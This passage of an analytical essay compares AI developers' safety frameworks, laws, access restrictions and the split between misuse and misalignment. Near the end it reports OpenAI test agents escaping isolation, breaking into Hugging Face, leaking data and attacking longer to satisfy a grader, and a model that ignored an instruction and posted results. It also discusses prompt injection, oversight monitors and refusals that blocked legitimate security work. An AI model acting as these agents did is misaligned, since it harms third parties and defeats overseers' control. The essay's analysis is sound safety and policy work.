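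Their second finding is that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with Medium capability for severe harm, because version 2 dropped the Medium level. "Allows" would be more accurate, since the first version also let OpenAI release Medium models, such as o1, which it rated Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. The finding still matters for misuse because of the gap just below the High threshold.

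Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories. The framework calls for evaluation of some risks in three categories and research in three more, and leaves the other 18 optional. These counts are a weak measure of how well the framework covers misuse, because the 24 categories include unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a policy on mass casualties was never meant to cover. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI also tests for several of the missing risks outside the framework. The omissions more relevant to misuse are in the category for weapons and cyberattacks, where the framework calls for no evaluation of high-yield explosives or lethal autonomous weapons.

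The paper lists three limits of the study. It examined one company's framework, considered only three parties, and did not systematically analyse how the framework interacts with its surroundings, including regulation. The third limit restricts the title's claim most, because a law can oblige a company to do what it had only asked of itself. The method also covers only the framework's text, so it can't show how often OpenAI's leadership has overruled its advisers.

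Mowshowitz reached much the same conclusion without a formal method. He called version 2 a "trust us" document that leadership can revise or set aside, though he credited OpenAI with being open about this. Stein-Perlman's account of the first version suggests that a fixed standard does little unless someone can enforce it. According to him, that version said independent third parties would audit OpenAI's evaluations, and OpenAI ignored this. He considered version 2, which leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, weaker but more honest.

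OpenAI says that it has since paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions were expensive, and no published threshold required them. They are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders sometimes use their discretion cautiously, but they don't establish what would happen if the leaders wanted to release a model and their own advisers objected.

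### Anthropic's fixed standard

Anthropic came closer to fixing its safeguards in advance. Its first policy, in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels that matched levels of dangerous capability with the protections they required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

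By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained two standards for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3): a deployment standard, which dealt with misuse, and a security standard, which dealt with theft of the model. Anthropic activated both that month for its model Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, before it had established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to:

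- map the threats and the ways in which an attacker could misuse the model;
- build several layers of defence, each meant to catch what earlier layers missed;
- show through red-teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently;
- find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep the risk down;
- state in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were working, and review it regularly;
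- set criteria for giving trusted users a less restricted version, and show that other controls made up the difference;
- document how the model would meet the same criteria on other companies' platforms.

Anthropic had to meet all of these criteria, whereas OpenAI can rely on one claim for a given route. A developer with excellent refusals but no way to fix a new jailbreak would fail Anthropic's standard but might pass OpenAI's. The red-teaming criterion also gives a rough level of assurance ("highly unlikely"), which OpenAI's framework lacks.

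Anthropic still left the choice of techniques open. In October 2024 it published a description of its planned ASL-3 safeguards, which had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for handling newly found jailbreaks. For example, a small, inexpensive model could scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Anthropic called the description non-binding, so it could change its classifiers without changing its standard. This weakens OpenAI's argument that a fixed standard would tie developers to outdated techniques.

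Anthropic could also change the standard. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard by excluding more kinds of insiders from the attackers Anthropic had to defend against. Anthropic described this as a minor revision. The change concerned theft, not misuse, but it shows that a company can adjust a fixed standard just as it starts to apply.

### Why Anthropic changed course

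Version 3.0, of February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference between the two depends on the threat:

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
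| Helping expert-backed teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and propose ways for governments to detect and respond to the threat | Meet a higher standard, at which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |

For known weapons, Anthropic has kept a minimum by promising not to fall below its existing protections. It also expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry but does not guarantee it. For new weapons, its plan falls short of what it thinks the industry needs. A critic who wants binding safeguards would find this gap alarming, but outsiders can at least see it because Anthropic has published both its plan and its recommendations.

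Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments for safety and it has yet to match them.

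Anthropic's other reason is that it found specific lists of controls "overly rigid" for future capabilities. It now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite wrote that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He also thought that people wrongly saw the policy as an unconditional promise to pause, and he held Anthropic responsible for that impression.

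The collective action argument is reasonable, but it supports the critics as much as Anthropic. If competition makes it too hard for one company to keep a strict standard alone, voluntary standards will tend to fail when they matter most. The remedy is a standard that applies to all developers. Anthropic accepts this, and says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

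In the meantime, Anthropic relies on publicity, publishing a roadmap of safety goals and grading its own progress. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The goal had a deadline and a measure set in advance, as the critics ask. But Anthropic assessed the result itself, and the goal measures its ability to find weaknesses rather than the number that remain.

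Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fourth revision in less than five months. Version 3.1 had clarified that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, a change Anthropic said would track the threat better. Some of these revisions tightened oversight, but the earlier weapons threshold lasted only three months, so nobody could treat it as fixed.

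### What the law adds

Governments have started to require frameworks. GovAI counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic in adopting one, and says these policies were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Their origin in company policies helps explain why the laws do more to hold developers to their own commitments than to set what those commitments should be.

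| | Having, publishing and following a framework | Content | What the developer still decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The largest developers must write a framework, publish it and comply with it | The framework must cover listed subjects, including risk thresholds, mitigations and how the developer judges whether they are adequate | The thresholds, the safeguards and the test of adequacy |
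| Safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice | Developers that sign must adopt a framework, follow it, give it to the EU's AI Office and, where necessary, publish a summary | They must define risk tiers, describe the safeguards for each tier, make safeguards robust to attacks such as jailbreaks, and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie, which safeguards to use and, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny, what counts as acceptable |
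| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly the same duties as in California | Broadly the same approach, with faster reporting of safety incidents | Largely the same matters as in California |

California's law partly addresses the argument of Coggins and colleagues. A large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. That requirement would have made little difference to Anthropic's rewrite, which the company announced and explained anyway.

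Which document the law covers also matters. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one California requires, and also uses it as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The legal duty to comply therefore applies most clearly to that document, and OpenAI's additional promises in the Preparedness Framework may remain voluntary. When legal requirements differ from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic likewise deals with them in separate documents.

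The EU code comes closest to what the critics want, because developers have to describe in advance which safeguards they would need at each tier. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and following the code is a recognised way to do that. A signatory can still choose tiers that suit its plans, but it has to justify them to a regulator, which OpenAI doesn't have to do for the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework.

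In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own policies said. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's. Illinois SB 315 belongs to the same group of state measures. How much any of these measures adds depends on whether it sets a level of protection that the developer didn't choose.

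Anthropic's chief executive now wants Congress to set such a level. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation based on five principles, including risk assessment, testing and auditing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposals would let the government block models judged unsafe and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

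thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents the five principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. Some safety experts told Common Dreams' readers that even this would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Federal legislation had largely stalled by then, though Stanton expected that to change once Democrats took control of Congress in January. A threshold written into law would give the critics a standard that is both fixed and binding, but legislators would first have to define "safe enough" in terms that someone can test, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet managed to do.

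## The case for wide access and light restrictions

A stricter standard, whoever sets it, also restricts people who mean no harm. Supporters of wide access point out that few users are malicious. In the hypothetical example of a detector that raises 100,000 false alarms to catch 99 dangerous requests, automatic blocking would turn away about a thousand honest requests for each dangerous one. If some of those come from people defending a hospital's network or developing a vaccine, blocking them could reduce safety overall. The net effect depends on how much honest users lose and how much malicious users would have gained.

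### Refusals that stop defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face's security team first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models for analysis. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy".

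The team then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download the model's weights, so Hugging Face could run it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days, and that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its systems.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from his team, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker for weaknesses. Developers need such scans, but a request to scan your own code can look just like a request to scan someone else's.

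In a July 2026 Reuters article, Soni and Singh reported fears that these refusals would drive customers to Chinese developers. The American developers would then also be unable to monitor those customers.

The evidence is weaker for biology. The American standards agency NIST found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models it was compared with. Some of the questions that US models block would presumably come from legitimate researchers, since treating a dangerous disease and spreading it require some of the same knowledge. But a count of blocked test questions doesn't measure how much real research the refusals delay.

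Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos's point is a good argument against giving everyone powerful attack tools, but it doesn't justify stopping a victim from reading its own logs. Developers can also answer Hugging Face's complaint by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, without loosening refusals for everyone.

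### Who passes the vetting

Vetting puts some legitimate users at a disadvantage, because they find it much harder than others to prove that they are legitimate. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A large bank has lawyers, a security department and probably a contact at the developer. A volunteer who maintains a popular piece of free software in the evenings may have none of these, even if millions of people depend on the software. The paperwork takes about the same effort for both, so it is a much greater burden for the volunteer. A small company that applies only once it is under attack may also be approved too late.

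The best reply is that giving a few well-chosen organisations access can protect many others. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after gaining access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Everyone who updated Firefox benefited, including people who would never have qualified for access to the model. Access does not explain all of the improvement, since Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits much better techniques for directing the models and filtering their output.

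This reply works well for widely shared software but does little for a small clinic with a badly configured network, since no outside supplier will find and fix that network's mistakes. Developers can reduce the problem by giving early help to a broader mix of defenders. The security blog jyn.dev notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for this, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, worked with foundations, governments and non-profits as well as companies.

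### Privacy and Private Safety Processing

To catch someone who spreads a dangerous project over many conversations, a developer normally has to keep those conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A hospital or law firm may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their information. Retention also creates another copy for hackers to steal, and identity checks make it easier to connect that copy to a named person.

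OpenAI offers some business customers "zero data retention", under which it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Its existing safeguards for these customers examine each interaction separately, so they can miss a pattern that only appears across several. On 19 August 2026 the company previewed a remedy called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it works:

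1. The customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together for signs of misuse.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, but none of the text.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer gets the full alert, can investigate it, and can choose to share the text with OpenAI in order to appeal.

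The one exception is images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps because the law requires it to report them.

If the system works as described, it removes much of the loss of privacy for these customers, but OpenAI's staff can no longer read a suspicious conversation unless the customer shares it. This tradeoff is reasonable when the customer is an honest hospital with one dangerous employee, because the hospital's security team can read the alert and investigate. It is worse when the customer is the malicious user, who then receives the full alert while OpenAI has to decide whether to impose a ban based only on a category and a severity score.

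OpenAI also lists coordination across accounts among the dangers it wants to detect, but it doesn't explain in its announcement how the system would connect records held by separate customers. The company planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September 2026. Anthropic similarly plans to let companies keep the data on their own servers or with particular cloud providers.

Private Safety Processing does not address the loss of privacy from identity checks, and OpenAI designed it for business customers, so people who use a public chatbot get no benefit from it. Supporters of monitoring can reasonably reply that most users would accept some loss of privacy to prevent a mass-casualty attack. The strength of that reply depends on the evidence that monitoring would prevent such an attack and that the model would have made the attack easier.

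### How much a novice gains

The strongest public evidence that models add little comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The internet-only group is a useful comparison for OpenAI's High threshold, which counts only help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

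Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 sessions of four hours each and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols or human guidance. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

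Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five people without them (6.6 per cent). The models gave no visible advantage, but the numbers are so small that the trial could easily have missed one. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

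Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had more people reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the evidence, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

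The models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. This supports the argument that models help beginners less than their high scores on biology exams suggest.

The models in the trial are now old, however. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the result can't be due to classifiers blocking answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The trial also didn't test whether AI helps with obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

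Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about a newer model and more capable attackers. In its June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced malicious actors. It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. This evidence is a developer's assessment of its own model, not a controlled trial.

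The two findings can both be true. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason models help experts more is that a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may waste a week on it. The trial is therefore a fair argument against heavy restrictions on novices using mid-2025 models, but it is much weaker evidence about a competent group using a model from 2026.

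In response to Anthropic's finding, supporters of wide access can point out that well-resourced attackers are also the most able to pass an identity check under a false name, or to buy the computers needed to run a model themselves. Safeguards may therefore work best against the people who would gain least from the model.

### What open-weight models change

An attacker who runs an open-weight model faces no monitoring or vetting and, as NIST notes, can get around its safeguards. If open-weight models can do nearly everything closed models can, restrictions on closed models mainly inconvenience honest customers.

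This argument depends on how far behind the open models are. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index combining many tests of general ability. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British AI Security Institute published in July, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

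| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

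A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability when the best models improve suddenly. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. According to The Decoder, the two institutes later tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks.

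Open models also catch up faster in some skills than in others. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding security flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8, but 54.4 per cent on a test of building working attacks from flaws, where Mythos 5 scored 78 (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them, so restrictions on closed models could still make it harder for attackers to build working attacks.

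During the lag, defenders with early access can find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in one month, which shows how much a well-prepared team can do. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A four-month lag may be plenty for a browser that updates itself but far too short for hospital equipment that nobody has updated in years.

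The window also has to serve its purpose again with each new model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would match it between January and April 2027, and they would probably cost less to run. In AISI's simulated network attack, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

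The same few months help defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. People can't be patched like software, and developing a new vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment can take much longer than four months. A delay is still worth having because it postpones the date when more people could attempt a biological attack. AISI tested only cyber capabilities and says its results can't support conclusions about others.

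Supporters of restrictions also reply that developers can choose not to release dangerous open-weight models. Papadatos says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. But two weeks is short compared with the lag, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models so far.

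Given the lag figures, closed developers should probably be strictest about abilities that open-weight models still lack, because a refusal can keep those abilities from an attacker for several months. Refusing to analyse attack logs protects almost nobody when the attacker can download GLM-5.2, and it can harm the victim, as Hugging Face's experience shows.

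## Can misuse be separated from misalignment?

Refusals and vetting keep dangerous help from people who might misuse it. An AI agent can also attack a computer system that nobody asked it to attack, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. OpenAI treats this as a separate problem from misuse, with separate safeguards. This separation helps OpenAI gather evidence or decide how to respond, but some safeguards work against both problems. If a developer switches off one of these shared safeguards to study misuse, it can also lose protection against a misaligned model.

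### Where OpenAI draws the line

Misuse and misalignment differ mainly in who intends the harm. A model that breaks into a bank because a hacker told it to is being misused. If an accountant asks the same model to reconcile some payments, and it breaks into the bank to get the records, the model is misaligned.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a misaligned model as one that "autonomously causes the harm". The word "autonomously" does not clearly separate misalignment from misuse, because an agent can now carry out a hacker's order without further help. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes such an attack, in which the model gets only a high-level goal. The harm is then both autonomous and intended by a user. Whether a user intended the harm is a more useful test, because it shows whether the developer needs to deal with the person or the model.

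For misuse, OpenAI has to cover each known route to harm with robustness, usage monitoring or trust-based access. For a misaligned model, it can choose from five other claims:

- **Lack of autonomous capability:** the model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself.
- **Value alignment:** the model applies human values in new situations without instructions, and shows very little sign of deception or scheming.
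- **Instruction alignment:** the model understands and follows instructions, even vague ones, and those instructions rule out severe harm.
- **Reliable and robust system oversight:** people and other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions and attempts to get around safeguards.
- **System architecture:** the model has no way to cause the harm, because the developer has restricted its permissions and its access to the outside world.

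OpenAI suggests testing value alignment by having red-teamers set up situations that might bring out bad behaviour. It would count any harmful action, including deception, as evidence of misalignment. To test oversight, red-teamers could train a deliberately hostile agent and measure how much of its harmful behaviour the monitors catch. OpenAI would also check whether a model can get past a weaker version of its security controls, since a model that can't should also be stopped by the full version.

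The first claim no longer does much to rule out cyberattacks by the newest models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical because it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore has to argue that such a model won't attack, that something will stop it, or that it can't reach a target.

### Which thresholds require which safeguards

OpenAI does not require both sets of safeguards for every dangerous capability. At the High threshold, version 2 of the framework requires:

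| Category | Against malicious users | Against a misaligned model | Security controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Yes, before external release | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Yes, for external release | Yes, for large-scale internal use | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | No | No | Yes |

Cybersecurity gets the extra safeguards because a model that is good at hacking could use that skill against its developer. OpenAI worries that such a model, if it could also work for long periods without direction, might bypass the company's isolation and monitoring. OpenAI could then become unable to track and reduce all the other risks. High biological capability is different because it involves the model helping a novice, who still has to make the weapon.

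In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company, which he thought much better than the first version's single sentence on alignment, but pointed out that only the cybersecurity category triggers these safeguards. But under "long-range autonomy", one of its Research Categories, OpenAI also lists a misalignment report as a potential response for models that reach High or Critical in any Tracked Category. It doesn't say whether the model must also have shown long-range autonomy, and a "potential" response is weaker than the requirement for cybersecurity.

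The gap looks largest for self-improvement. A model that speeds up AI research works inside the company, where it could do damage without attacking anyone. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* gives the example of a model that changes a few numbers, hides inconvenient results or steers researchers towards false leads. Security controls might limit what such a model can reach, but they are a poor way to detect whether it has tampered with the research. In practice the gap may be small, because a model that can do a research engineer's work will often also be good enough at hacking for the cybersecurity requirements to apply.

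The table also leaves out misalignment in publicly released models, but OpenAI has gone further than its framework's text. In *Path to Astra*, it said the risk of unauthorised actions applies to external deployment as well as internal development. It then added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra with tools, according to its safety overview.

### How other policies divide the problem

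Most of the other major policies also separate misuse from harm that a model causes without being asked to, though they use different terms. Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the year of each edition.

| Policy | Misuse | Harm by a model acting on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Three claims, mostly about users | Five claims about the model and the system around it |
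| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons | A separate threshold for models in a position to commit serious sabotage |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | A separate, exploratory approach to misalignment |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons | No separate category |
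| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | "Malicious use" | "Loss of control" |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Weapons, cyber offence and harmful manipulation | Loss of control, as a separate risk |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote partly to meet the code, shows the EU's division most clearly. It describes cyber offence largely in terms of what malicious actors gain, such as lower barriers to entry. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including when the model evades the controls of its developer or user. The same break-in could therefore count as cyber offence if a customer ordered it and as loss of control if the model did it unasked.

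OpenAI also measures misuse and misalignment on different scales. Its tiers for cyber offence describe the attacks a model can help with or carry out, while its tiers for loss of control describe how independently the model can work and how well it can deceive people or avoid detection. OpenAI calls the loss of control scale exploratory, except for the risks of self-improvement, so a developer can currently place a model more confidently on the misuse scale.

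### Why the division is useful

Good results on misuse tests reveal little about misalignment. Astra's refusal rate in the cyber jailbreak tests measures how often it refuses requests for forbidden help, not whether it would break into another company's computer if that were the easiest way to complete a permitted task. A model could also behave perfectly with honest users and still be jailbroken.

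Misuse and misalignment also call for different remedies. OpenAI can ban a malicious user without affecting other users. If an honest user's agent misbehaves, a ban doesn't help because the next customer gets the same model. The developer has to retrain the model, restrict what it can access or withdraw it. Vetting users doesn't help either, because checking a customer's identity doesn't show how the model will behave.

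Progress on misalignment can make misuse worse. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around faithfulness to human intent in October 2026. Models are meant to work out what people want instead of following instructions literally, which should make agents less likely to do something absurd when a task is badly worded. But a model that understands intent well is also more useful to a terrorist. OpenAI lists minimising harm as a separate value, and preventing misuse still depends largely on refusals.

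### Four cases

Misuse is easiest to separate from misalignment when a hostile user has an obedient model. AISI tested the ability such a user would exploit by giving two models the goal of gaining administrative control of part of a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and the network had no security staff to respond to an attack. Both models did what the testers wanted, so the result is not evidence of misalignment. It suggests that a hostile user might need to supply little more than the goal. OpenAI would have to stop that user with refusals, monitoring or vetting.

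Suppose a hospital asks an agent to look for weaknesses in the hospital's network, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network as well. The hospital is innocent and would have passed any identity check. Transformer describes a milder case among OpenAI's own staff, in which an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. The relevant safeguards in such cases are better alignment, oversight and limits on what the agent can reach.

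Monitoring could show the same break-in whether a hacker ordered it or a hospital's agent did it without being asked, so the two cases may be hard to tell apart. A hacker could also order an attack and then blame the agent. With Astra, OpenAI may respond to a suspected misaligned action in ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex by pausing the task and asking the user to review it. An honest hospital would stop the agent, but a hacker would tell it to continue. The review therefore works much better against misalignment than against misuse, and OpenAI has to decide which problem it is facing before it chooses a response.

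An attack that subverts someone else's agent doesn't fit neatly under either misuse or misalignment. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The attacker intends harm but may have no account with the developer, in which case the developer can't vet or ban them. The user is innocent, and the model may be following instructions, but from the wrong person. OpenAI puts "subversion by an adversary" in its appendix on misaligned models, even though a malicious person is behind it. This is sensible because the remedies are mostly the same as for misalignment. The model has to distinguish legitimate instructions from injected ones, and the system around it has to limit the damage if it fails. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

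The last case is an employee who uses a model with reduced refusals. Researchers need such models to measure dangerous capabilities, but Transformer reports a worry that a malicious insider could use one to launch a massive cyberattack or give a model's weights to a foreign government. That would be misuse, but OpenAI requires its High safeguards against misuse only for external release. For a High model, protection against a dishonest employee comes mainly from the security controls, which limit each person's access and cover internal as well as external adversaries. OpenAI says its approach to Critical models must be robust to malicious insiders, but the framework doesn't specify those safeguards. If the employee is honest, the danger is that the model will do something nobody asked for while its refusals are reduced.

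The cases suggest that intention is a good way to sort the routes to harm but not the safeguards, since the same safeguard can work against more than one route. OpenAI's appendix on misalignment says that safeguards for robustness and usage monitoring may complement the misalignment claims, because they also limit a misaligned model's use of its own or another model's abilities. A classifier that blocks attack commands can block them whether the user or the model intended the attack. OpenAI doesn't mention that safeguards against misalignment would often limit misuse too. For example, an agent without internet access can't attack a bank, either for a hacker or on its own initiative.

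### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online, communicated through channels they weren't allowed to use, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of this. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

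The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Some agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra attacks did not raise their scores.

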